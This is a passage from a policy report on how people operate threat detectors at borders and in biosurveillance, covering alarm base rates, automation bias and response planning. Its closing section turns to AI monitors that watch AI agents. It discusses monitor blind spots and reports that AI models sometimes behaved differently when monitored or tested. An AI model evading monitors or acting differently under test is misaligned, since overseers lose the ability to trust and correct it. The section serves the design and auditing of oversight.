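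Agencies could still give the public more information than they do now. An agency can disclose who tested a detector, when they tested it, which software version they used, how many independent trials they ran, and whether the detector met a requirement set beforehand. It can also publish how many serious findings remain open and for how long they have been open. None of this would show a smuggler what gets through, but it would have shown the public that the Border Patrol had left some of its deficiencies open for four years.

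## Preparing operators for false alarms and silent misses

In the covert test that GAO described in 2006, the radiation portals alarmed and officers cleared the vehicles anyway. Psychologists have studied both this kind of failure and the opposite one, in which people assume a silent detector means there is nothing to find, for decades. Most of their subjects were students or airport screeners, so the results apply to radiation, biological and chemical detection mainly by analogy.

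### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance means carrying on as normal when it is silent. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measures both as shares:

compliance = alarms the person acts on / all alarms

reliance = silences the person accepts / all silences

A sensible officer would base compliance on how often alarms are real, and reliance on how often silence is correct. In the earlier example of ten million trucks and one threat, about one alarm in 11,000 is real, and about one silent passage in 100 million is a missed threat. An officer who treated every alarm as false and every silence as safe would almost never be wrong. Because threats are rare, a detector can lead officers both to doubt its alarms and to trust its silence too much.

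Officers also find out about most false alarms within minutes but hardly ever about misses, so their experience on the job encourages both habits.

### The cry-wolf effect

People who have heard many false alarms may respond to later alarms slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and the rest answered all of the alarms or none.

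Matching is a poor strategy when missing an emergency does serious harm. A student who could not tell true alarms from false ones, and answered a quarter of them, would ignore three quarters of the real emergencies. An officer who matched in the truck example would answer about one alarm per ten million trucks. Nobody has shown that people match at such low rates, and port procedure sends every truck that sets off an alarm to secondary inspection. False alarms there are more likely to lead officers to inspect carelessly than to ignore an alarm.

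Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the damage done by false alarms and misses. They had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. The gauge failed in half of the 80 scored trials. One group had no automated aid, another had a perfect one, and the other two had aids that were wrong in 40% of trials. The students in those last two groups knew which kind of error to expect.

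| Aid | Alarms and misses in 80 trials | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) | Response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.03 | 0.91 seconds (same trials, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 40 true alarms | 3.20 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 true alarms, 32 false | 2.04 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 true alarms, 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.37 seconds |

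The students whose aid raised false alarms did worse than those with no aid. They still answered 93% of its true alarms, but they took about four times as long as the group with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also did worse at the joystick task while the aid was silent, which suggests that they had stopped relying on its silence. Misses reduced only the students' reliance on the aid's silence.

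Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. That may not hold for security work, because the students in the experiment were shown after every trial whether they had been right, and a border officer gets no such feedback when a threat passes. The feedback let students with the miss-prone aid see its misses, and they went along with only 5% of them. The groups were also small, with eight students each before the researchers excluded one.

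Frequent false alarms do not always stop people from responding to true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 real-world warnings that two aircraft were getting too close, about 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. The controllers could see the aircraft on their own displays and often acted before the warning came.

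England's outbreak analysts had even more reason to lose interest, since only about one alarm in 1,100 led staff to alert colleagues. But their job still required them to score each one. Simulator results are mixed too. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that participants ignored warnings from both a more reliable and a less reliable system, and it cites other experiments in which compliance stayed similar as false alarm rates changed. The controllers and analysts had other information and a duty to deal with each alarm. These two conditions may protect against the cry-wolf effect better than a lower false alarm rate alone.

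### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to act on an automated aid's recommendation, or lack of one, rather than on other available evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999, using 80 students and a simple flight simulator. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always right.

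The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpit design. However, the students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it. An aid can therefore improve average performance while making people much worse at catching its mistakes, which in security screening could include missing the only real threat.

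On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. An agency can't rule out automation bias by confirming that its officers know the detector makes mistakes.

Professional experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. There is little security research on wrong advice from learned software, but Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied its effect on 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists assigned each breast X-ray to a standard category after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most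 experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that both novices and experts monitor automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not correct this. Operating portals remotely frees officers for other work, which would compete for their attention in this way. Remote operation could still be a good use of staff, but nobody should rely on those officers to catch what the portal misses.

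### Overlooking rare threats

People miss rare things even without an automated aid. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Some of these misses may have been hasty keypresses, because people in a later experiment caught many of their mistakes when they could correct their last answer.

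*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one. The average shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change, and professionals were not reliably different from novices. Small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, so the true average may be lower.

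The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming how rare the targets were. Caruso and colleagues point out that many real searches offer little feedback, so experiments may exaggerate the problem. Radiation alarms may be an exception, since officers learn from almost every secondary inspection that the alarm was false.

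Most of these comparisons used targets in 2% to 5% of trials. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with much rarer targets. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Smuggled nuclear material is far rarer, but a portal officer doesn't search for it in a picture, so the 27% figure is not a precise estimate of detection rates at ports. The effect is more relevant to an officer reading a cargo scan or an analyst looking through disease reports.

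### Baggage screeners with an automated aid

The closest evidence from working security staff comes from airports, where software marks parts of an X-ray image that might contain explosives. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a test of 100 certified screeners, 98 of whom were included in the analysis. Two groups used a simulated aid that marked 75% of the bombs and 9% of the harmless images. About one alarm in four was real, a far higher share than any border detector could achieve. The bombs were easier to recognise in one group's images than in the other's.

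| What the screeners did | Easier images | Harder images |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on a true alarm | 58% | 46% |
| Acted on a false alarm | 13% | 8% |
| Passed a bomb that the aid had missed | 60% | 82% |

The screeners acted on true alarms much more often than on false ones, so they were not ignoring alarms at random. But they cleared about half of the true alarms and passed most of the bombs the aid missed. The same people can therefore show low compliance and high reliance with the same aid, and in this case compliance fell and reliance rose as the task became harder.

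These rates imply that screeners using the aid found about 54% of the bombs in the easier images and 39% in the harder ones, while the aid alone found 75%. Even so, on the easier images, screeners with the aid found more bombs than a group without it.

Huegli and colleagues recommend a physical search whenever the aid alarms. If the search always found the bomb and screeners treated unmarked images as before, detection would rise to about 85% for the easier images and 80% for the harder ones. Staff would also have to search the 9% of harmless bags that the aid marks, and screeners had cleared about nine in ten of those on screen. Written procedures for radiation portals already include the same rule.

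A later experiment shows that screeners can catch many of the bombs an aid misses. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2025), a newsletter from a Swiss centre that also supplies screener training, summarises this test of 112 airport screeners. The aid again detected 75% of bombs, but screeners using it found more than 90%, apparently because the bombs in this test were easier for trained staff to recognise.

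In the same experiment, when the aid marked a harmless area and the bag contained another kind of weapon elsewhere, screeners were more likely to miss some of those weapons. CASRA recommends telling screeners to inspect the whole image after an alarm. A radiation alarm could narrow an officer's attention in a similar way. An officer who finds a load of tile that seems to explain the alarm still has to consider whether something else is in the truck.

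Asking officers whether they trust a detector can't replace observing what they do. In the 2022 experiment, screeners' trust ratings had no significant relationship with either compliance or reliance.

### How little is known about the actual operators

None of the experiments above tested officers at radiation portals, health officials receiving BioWatch results or people carrying chemical detectors. The public evidence on these operators is mostly audits and records. In CBP's covert tests, some officers did not follow procedure, and Kuhn and colleagues' data from more than 15 radiation sites include what operators entered after alarms. Neither source separates compliance from reliance or gives a rate for either.

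The results might also differ for health officials because their work is different. A baggage screener decides within seconds, many times an hour, and can see the bag's contents, while a health official may face one positive air filter in a career and can call in experts before acting. Boredom with false alarms may matter less for that official than never having practised the response to a true one.

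The operator of a chemical detector is in a harder position, because the reading may determine whether people keep their masks on. False alarms in the Gulf War gave troops good reason to stop believing their detectors, but the accounts of that war do not record how often troops complied with the alarms.

An agency can therefore use airport results to anticipate what might go wrong at a port or a city health department, but not to predict how often. If it needs a rate, it will have to measure one with its own staff.

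### Remedies that changed little

Working with a partner made no reliable difference to either kind of error in Skitka's second experiment, in which 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs worked together, all with the same kind of aid. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid did not help either, nor did telling students they must check each one.

Students who were taught about automation bias and how to avoid it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions from the aid, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary training. But they missed just as many events that the aid did not announce. The training may have taught them to question the aid's instructions, which is easier than noticing an event it has missed.

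Letting operators experience failures during training is sensible, but it does not guarantee good decisions later. The screeners in the 2022 experiment knew the aid's error rates and had practised on 56 images with feedback before the test, yet they still cleared about half of its true alarms. Practice may have left them better informed, but the experiment had no untrained group for comparison.

Graded alarms, which separate a confident warning from a doubtful one, also have weak support. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested them in a simulated subway checkpoint where 30% of bags contained a forbidden item. With aids that were right 70% or 80% of the time, graded alarms were no better than a plain "Danger" or "Safe". With a 90% reliable aid they were worse, and d′ was 1.87 for person and aid together, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone. The study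 had only 18 participants, all graduate students, with six at each reliability level. This is too small a sample to rule out graded alarms, but the results are a reason to test them before buying.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested two kinds of transparency in a simulated ship collision-avoidance task. Showing a confidence estimate beside each of the aid's recommendations had no benefit. Telling people beforehand which features of the situation the aid used made them follow it more and perform better. For a detector, this would mean explaining in training what it measures and what it cannot, which costs little and doesn't slow screening. Whether this would help with rare threats is unknown.

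An operator can also record a judgement before seeing the software's answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Answering first seems to make people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. A baggage screener or an epidemiologist could work this way, but a portal officer has little to judge before the alarm except the truck and its paperwork.

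### Inserting test threats

Inserting test threats has the best experimental support of these remedies. Many airports already use Threat Image Projection, which adds a stored picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test. Together with covert tests, it raises the share of bags that appear to contain a threat to about 2–4%, according to Huegli and colleagues. Agencies use it mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

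*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such tests also help people find real targets. Students searched for a rare letter among similar ones. When the researchers inserted extra trials that always contained a target, the students found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials, with almost no increase in false alarms. In the experiment that tracked eye movements, detection rose from 68% to about 76%.

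The benefit did not extend to targets that the researchers never inserted. When students had to look for two letters and every test contained the same one, detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking showed that this was because the students looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often in the tests. An agency that always tests its officers with the same few simulated threats may therefore improve their performance only on those threats. It needs to vary the tests and include kinds of threat that officers have not seen before, as with a detector's own test set.

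The number of tests matters too. In the first experiment, 50 of the 300 trials in a block were inserted tests, far more than an airport uses. CBP's covert-testing team averaged 18 operations a year across the country, so most officers probably never encountered one. Such rare tests can show whether a port's procedure works, but they are unlikely to change what an officer expects from the next alarm.

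A port could insert simulated alarms into the officers' display much more often. Each one should require the full response until the system reveals that it was a test, because officers who can guess which alarms are tests will learn to treat real ones as tests too. The software also needs a reliable way to cancel a test, and someone else must be available to respond to a real alarm while an officer is busy with a simulated one.

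Simulated alarms train only compliance. To test reliance, the agency has to stage a threat that the detector does not report and see whether anyone finds it another way. A screener might spot it in an X-ray image, but an officer at a radiation portal may have nothing to spot, since nobody can see or feel the radiation from a passing truck.

### What a person adds to the detector

Agencies often describe a person's involvement as a safeguard, and some laws require human oversight. Its value depends on what the person knows that the detector does not. Suppose an officer sees only "alarm" or "no alarm" and acts on a share c of the alarms. If d is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the combined rates are

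detection rate = cd

false alarm rate = cf

An officer who cannot tell true alarms from false ones can only reduce the detection rate and the false alarm rate by the same factor. In the truck example, dismissing half of the alarms would cut the false ones from 10,000 to 5,000, but would also cut the detection rate from 90% to 45%. The share of real alarms would stay at one in 11,000. The officer could also stop some trucks that set off no alarm, but without other information this would amount to random inspection.

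Showing the officer the detector's score as well helps a little, because the officer can dismiss the weakest alarms first. But this has the same effect as raising the alarm threshold, which the software could do more consistently. An explanation produced from the same reading may expose an obvious error, such as a faulty panel, but it can't supply a measurement that the sensor never made.

The air traffic controllers could see the aircraft on a display, and the screeners who found over 90% of bombs had an image they could interpret. An officer at a portal usually gets comparable information only after an alarm, from the handheld identifier, the cargo documents and an opened door. Telling officers to stay vigilant will therefore do little to reduce the portal's misses, because a missed truck sets off no alarm.

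Good additional information helps only if the procedure uses it well. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ways of combining inspectors and software on images from a working checkpoint in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*. They recommend giving priority to rejecting a bag where safety requirements are strict, and to clearing it where crowds are heavy. In a hypothetical case, software finds 75% of threats and a person, judging separately, finds 60%. If their misses are unrelated, together they find 90% of threats when either can stop a bag, but only 45%, fewer than either alone, when both must agree to stop it.

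An agency can measure how its own officers affect detection by scoring the detector alone, and then the detector with its officers, on the same test threats. These should include some threats that the detector misses. If the officers lower the detection rate, the agency should stop letting them dismiss alarms before the secondary inspection. If they never find anything the detector missed, the agency should stop counting them as protection against misses.

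## Deciding what to do when an alarm cannot be checked

An officer can usually find out why a truck set off a radiation portal by taking another reading and looking inside. But when an air filter tests positive, a health official may have to decide what to do about a full stadium before anyone knows what the result means. The official needs a response that suits an unconfirmed alarm and a way to judge how useful another check would be.

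### Four ways to settle an alarm

| How someone can settle it | Typical alarm | Time needed | How the check can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the container | Truck at a radiation portal | Minutes to hours | The officer finds tile and stops looking |
| Run a slower laboratory test | Positive air filter | Hours to days | The test responds to the same harmless organism |
| Wait for events | Rise in emergency visits | Days to weeks | A successful response prevents the illness that would have confirmed the alarm |
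| Nobody can settle it | Chemical reading from a vapour that has blown away | Never | Officials record the alarm as false because nothing happened |

An agency can sometimes make an alarm easier to check. Many chemical alarms in the Gulf War could not be settled because laboratories had no sample to test. If an alarm automatically switches on a sample collector, as DHS planned for BD21, the laboratory has a sample to test. For an agency that can rarely settle its alarms, a collector may be a better purchase than a slightly more accurate detector.

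Waiting to see whether people fall ill can mislead officials even when the alarm was real. If they hand out medicine in time and nobody falls ill, the two weeks after a real alarm look the same as the two weeks after a false one. Staff should therefore save samples at the start, as long as this does not delay the response.

The agency should also count unresolved alarms separately. If it has 1,000 alarms, traces 900 to harmless causes and never resolves the other 100, the share of real alarms is between 0 and 10%. Recording all 1,000 as false would put that share at 0%, even though the agency never established that the other 100 were false.

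### What a second test adds

In the earlier example, ten million trucks pass through the portals and one carries a threat. The first detector raises about 10,000 false alarms and has a 90% chance of catching the threat, so about one alarm in 11,000 is real. Suppose officers give every alarm a second test, which detects 95% of threats and has a 1% false alarm rate.

If the two tests make independent errors, 100 of the 10,000 false alarms (1%) remain, and the expected number of true alarms falls from 0.9 to 0.855. The positive predictive value is then 0.855 / 100.855, or about 0.85%, so about one in 118 of the remaining alarms is real.

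But if half of the original false alarms also trigger the second test, because the same cargo causes errors in both, those 5,000 remain along with 1% of the other 5,000, for a total of 5,050. The predictive value is then about 0.017%, roughly a fiftieth of what it was with independent errors.

More generally, let s be the share of the first detector's false alarms that fool the second test for a shared reason. Let f₂ be the second test's false alarm rate on the rest, and d₂ the share of the threats caught by the first detector that it also catches. A positive second test multiplies the odds of a threat by

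d₂ / (s + (1 − s)f₂)

| Share of false alarms with a shared cause (s) | False alarms left | Odds multiplied by | Remaining alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 1 in 118 |
| 1% | 199 | 48 | 1 in 230 |
| 10% | 1,090 | 8.7 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 50% | 5,050 | 1.9 | 1 in 5,900 |

Even a 1% overlap halves the benefit. The multiplier can never exceed 1/s, where s is the overlap, so with a 50% overlap, a second test that was perfect in every other respect could at most double the odds. An agency in that position needs a different kind of test, because a more accurate version of the same one would hardly help. A third test with the same error rates, if it were independent of the first two, would raise the probability from 0.85% to about 45%.

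Tests that use different data can still be wrong for the same reason. A frightening news story can send healthy people both to search engines and to clinics, so an outbreak detector that uses search data and one that uses clinic visits may both raise a false alarm. Similarly, one load of naturally radioactive tile can set off two radiation portals.

An agency that uses a second test to confirm alarms needs to know the test's false alarm rate on harmless cargo that has already set off the first detector. Vendors may instead quote the rate on ordinary traffic. A port can measure the rate it needs because its officers find the cause of most alarms. If they tried the second test on 300 trucks whose alarms they had already traced to harmless cargo, and none set it off, the rate would probably be below 1%.

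Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*, reports that the DHS Science and Technology Directorate already tests about 16 biological detection technologies side by side and wants to add test sites. One of the directorate's advisers said, according to the same article, that biosurveillance would need a blend of technologies. Combining detectors will help only if they make different mistakes, so DHS should use these tests to measure and report how often each pair of devices raises the same false alarm.

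Confirmation also lowers overall detection from 90% to 85.5%, because the second test wrongly clears 5% of the threats that the first detector caught. If the errors are independent, about one cleared truck in 220,000 carries a threat, which is still about 45 times the rate among all trucks before screening. A port can reasonably release most of these trucks, but they deserve extra attention in any later audit.

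### How officials handled BioWatch alarms

BioWatch alarms have repeatedly forced officials to decide how to respond before they could be sure the threat was real. In 2005, officials considered closing the National Mall in Washington because of one alarm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds*. Others threatened to disrupt the 2004 Super Bowl, the 2006 baseball playoffs and the 2008 Democratic National Convention in Denver. Health authorities disregarded the alert each time, sometimes after hours of tense deliberation.

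The Denver alarm came on the convention's closing day, a few hours before Barack Obama was due to accept the presidential nomination. State health officials spent six hours on discussion and further tests before deciding the alert was a mistake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Homeland Security faulted for BioWatch biological defense system*, and Obama spoke on schedule.

The further tests justify the officials' decision better than the fact that they turned out to be right, since almost anyone who ignored every BioWatch alarm would also have been right. In a real attack, however, six hours would have been a long time for people who had breathed the agent to wait for treatment.

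The same article describes officials weighing mass evacuations, emergency medicines and the closure of major venues. Because their only options were drastic, they had good reason to wait. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told White House aides in 2011 that they would not release emergency medicines on a BioWatch alert alone.

Waiting for other evidence before starting treatment is reasonable given BioWatch's record of false alarms, but it weakens DHS's case for the system. DHS's modelled 75% reduction in casualties depends on people getting treatment sooner, so the time spent gathering evidence reduces the benefit. A fair estimate of BioWatch's value would have to include that delay.

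### Matching the response to the evidence

BioWatch's procedure requires laboratory verification before officials decide on any response, according to GAO. BD21's plan was to allow minor precautions after a positive field test, but no medicine until the laboratory had reported. This is a graded response, in which stronger evidence permits more drastic action.

Ulvila and Gaffney's rule for answering alarms also works for one action at a time. Let P be the probability that the alarm is real, K the cost of an action if the alarm is false, and B the harm the action prevents if the alarm is real. The action is worth taking if

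P > K / (K + B)

The table uses invented figures for a concert hall.

| Action | Cost if the alarm is false | Harm prevented if it is real | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect the ventilation | $5,000 | $5 million | 0.1% |
| Close the hall | $2 million | $50 million | 3.8% |
| Hand out medicine | $20 million | $80 million | 20% |

Suppose one in 150 alarms at this hall, about 0.7%, is real. At that probability, the manager should redirect the ventilation and leave the doors open. A positive field test that multiplies the odds by 10 raises the probability to about 6%, which is enough to close the hall. If an independent laboratory test then multiplies the odds by 95, the probability reaches 86% and officials should hand out medicine.

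If half of the field test's false positives also test positive in the laboratory, a positive laboratory result multiplies the odds by only 1.9. The probability then rises to 11%, too low to justify the medicine. A plan that simply requires "laboratory confirmation" would treat the two results as equal.

The rule can also show how long to wait. Let h be the extra harm that each hour of delay causes if the alarm is real. Waiting t hours for a reliable test costs Pht on average, and saves (1 − P)K by avoiding a needless response. Waiting is therefore better than acting at once as long as

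t < (1 − P)K / (Ph)

Suppose each hour's delay in closing the hall would cause $20 million of harm in a real attack. After the first alarm, the manager could wait up to about 15 hours for a test before closing the hall, so an eight-hour laboratory test would be quick enough. After the positive field test, the limit falls to about an hour and a half, and the laboratory test would be far too slow.

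Even a cheap step becomes expensive if the detector alarms often. A false alarm every day would cost this hall about $1.8 million a year in ventilation changes alone. With so many false alarms, probably fewer than 0.1% of alarms would be real, and the rule would no longer justify even changing the ventilation. If the crowd notices what the staff are doing and rushes for the exits, the step would also cost much more than the table shows, so the agency should find out how people react before it calls a step minor.

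### A procedure agreed in advance

The agency should work out these figures before an alarm, so that it can write a plan while it has time to consult the people who would carry it out.

For each action, the plan should name one person who can order it, and a deputy. A building manager can control the ventilation, but only a senior health official should release medicine. Requiring everyone to agree takes longer than people expect. If each of four offices independently has a 90% chance of answering within an hour, the chance that all four will is only 66%.

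For each action, the plan should describe the evidence needed in terms that staff can check. "Positive on two tests for different stretches of DNA" is better than "high confidence", which people interpret differently under pressure.

Each decision also needs a time limit and a default. Without a default, officials who cannot agree in effect ignore the alarm. The best default is often to keep minor precautions in place until someone with authority lifts them or orders something stronger.

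The detector should store its raw readings from before and after the alarm, along with the software version, the threshold and the date of the last test with a known sample. The agency should store the same information for some randomly chosen periods without an alarm, because investigators need ordinary readings for comparison to tell what was unusual about the alarm. Staff should also keep part of any physical sample for a second laboratory.

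Afterwards, reviewers from outside the office that bought or runs the detector should examine the decisions. They should see every alarm that led to drastic action and a random sample of those that officials dismissed. They should judge each decision by what officials knew at the time, because otherwise a lucky guess will look like good practice.

### Auditing the silent cases

Officials also rely on the detector when they let a truck go because no alarm sounded. Random checks of these trucks, like random checks of suppressed alarms, are nearly useless for finding smuggled weapons, but they can reveal more common problems, such as a failed panel or cargo that does not match its documents.

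Random checks work much better where the target is common. If there is a real outbreak in 2% of the weeks when an outbreak detector raises no alarm, investigating 150 randomly chosen weeks without alarms gives a 95% chance of finding at least one outbreak.

An agency can learn more from the same number of checks by concentrating on doubtful cases, if it then corrects its estimates for the uneven sampling. For example, a port that wants to know how often its software misidentifies the cargo in trucks it lets through could check a larger share of the trucks whose cargo is hard to identify.

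| Group of silent cases | Cases | Share checked | Mistakes found | Estimated mistakes in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score just below the threshold | 10,000 | 10% | 5 | 50 |
| Low score | 990,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |

The port gets each estimate by dividing the number of mistakes found by the share of cases checked. The single mistake found among the low scores accounts for about 95% of the estimated total. An estimate from one case is very uncertain, but a port that checked only the doubtful cases would have reported 50 mistakes without knowing that there might be many more.

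If auditors notice only a fraction *a* of problems and find none in *n* cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the problem rate of about 3/(*an*) instead of 3/*n*. For 300 cases and auditors who notice half of the problems, the limit is 2% rather than 1%. The agency can estimate *a* by slipping some cases with known problems into the audit. It should also choose the cases at random and keep the list from the staff whose work is being audited.

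### What US and EU rules require

The main US federal rules on agencies' use of AI are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, an AI use is "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. For those uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it in use, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They had until April 2026 to comply.

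The memorandum exempts AI that forms part of a national security system, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. It is also unclear how the definition of high-impact AI applies to a detector. An agency could argue that a portal alarm is not a principal basis for any serious decision, because an officer inspects the truck before acting. That argument is weaker when the portal does not alarm, since the truck may leave with no further radiation check. An overseer should ask whether the agency classes its detector as high-impact and whether it has granted any waivers.

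In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign competent people to this oversight and to keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The high-risk border uses it lists mainly involve systems that assess or identify people, so a detector that measures cargo may fall outside that list. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

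Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can lift this requirement for police and border work. The second person may catch a careless mistake by the first. But their checks are not necessarily independent, because a poor image that makes two strangers look alike can mislead both checkers.

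Both sets of rules require monitoring during use and a person who can intervene. Neither specifies how much evidence each response needs, how long officials may wait, or how many cases without an alarm they should check. An agency could comply fully and still have no plan for a decision like the one officials faced in Denver.

### Who runs DHS's detectors now

Until 2026, an overseer could usually take questions about these detectors to CWMD first. The appropriations act of 30 April 2026 split CWMD's work among seven parts of DHS. The table adds up the amounts in the act's explanatory statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*.

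| Part of DHS | What it received | Funding for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary | Risk assessment, planning of detection systems, the biosurveillance center | $57.2 million |
| CBP | Portal support and purchases, rail scanning, handheld and portable detectors | $42.1 million |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | Biological Support Program, training, help for cities, operational support | $216.7 million |
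| Science and Technology Directorate | Research, forensics and development of detectors | $54.4 million |
| Transportation Security Administration, Coast Guard and Secret Service | Portable and handheld detectors | $4.6 million |

The explanatory statement dates from January, but CRS lists the same transfers in the enacted law. The *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* ties the Office of the Secretary's funding to the amounts in the statement.

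Congress evidently saw a risk in dividing the work. The statement directs the Secretary to appoint a senior coordinator for the whole department and to explain within 90 days how DHS would keep CWMD's former functions from deteriorating. That deadline fell at the end of July. DHS must also brief the appropriations committees on its AI activities and new uses of AI, which gives Congress a chance to ask about detectors.

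Separating the researchers from the users could make testing more independent. It could also leave disputes unresolved, such as the one between CWMD and CBP over which threats the new portals had to detect. The coordinator would need enough authority to settle such disputes.

The arrangement may not last. The administration's 2027 request, published before the 2026 act became law, would move CWMD's former strategy, risk, research and testing work into a new office in the department's cybersecurity agency. The explanatory statement's table also has no line called BioWatch. An overseer should get DHS to state in writing which office receives a BioWatch alarm, who decides on the federal response, and who must now answer GAO's open recommendations.

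### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

AI developers face a similar problem with AI agents, which can work for long periods with little supervision. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says it is typical to have one advanced AI agent monitor another. The monitor reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes while planning them.

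The base-rate arithmetic is the same as for trucks. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day, and ten involve serious misconduct. A monitor that detects 90% of misconduct and has a 0.1% false alarm rate would raise nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so less than 1% of its alarms would be real. It would also miss one case a day, and nobody would know unless that case caused visible harm. Reviewers who read a random 10,000 of the tasks that raised no alarm would have only a 1% chance of finding it.

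Correlated checks are a problem here too. Two AI monitors with similar training may have the same blind spots. They may also read the same reasoning text, and if it leaves out something important, neither will see it there. Traditional security and network monitoring, which AISI describes as working alongside AI monitors, uses other evidence, such as a network log that records which computers an agent contacted, whatever the agent wrote about its plans. Developers could measure the overlap between two monitors as a port would, by checking how many of the first one's known false alarms also set off the second.

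AI monitors are much easier to test than radiation and biological detectors. A developer can restart an agent from the same saved point and repeat a test thousands of times at little cost, with no dangerous material. But even 3,000 runs of one scenario don't test the monitor in any other scenario.

Ground truth is harder to define for AI agents than for radiation detectors. A truck either contains nuclear material or does not, but two careful reviewers may disagree about whether an agent acted wrongly when it deleted a file to finish its task. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls for monitoring that detects mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. These differ in seriousness and probably in frequency, so a single detection rate for all of them would mean little.

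Small labelling errors can also ruin an audit. If reviewers examine 10,000 silent tasks, only one of which involves misconduct, and wrongly label 1% of the others as misconduct, they will report about 100 misses when there was only one. To limit this, developers can define misconduct before the audit and have a second reviewer judge every reported miss without seeing the first verdict. They should also publish how often the reviewers disagreed.

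A more fundamental difference is that an AI agent may recognise a test, whereas a radioactive source gives off the same radiation in a test as it does in a smuggler's truck. AI models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether anyone was monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. If an agent behaves well whenever it suspects a test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal what it does in ordinary use. Tests built from real tasks should be harder to recognise, though a developer would still have to check whether the agent can tell them from ordinary use.

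The current trend in AI oversight is unfavourable. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and other research to warn in *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of AI oversight could erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, had evidence from tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

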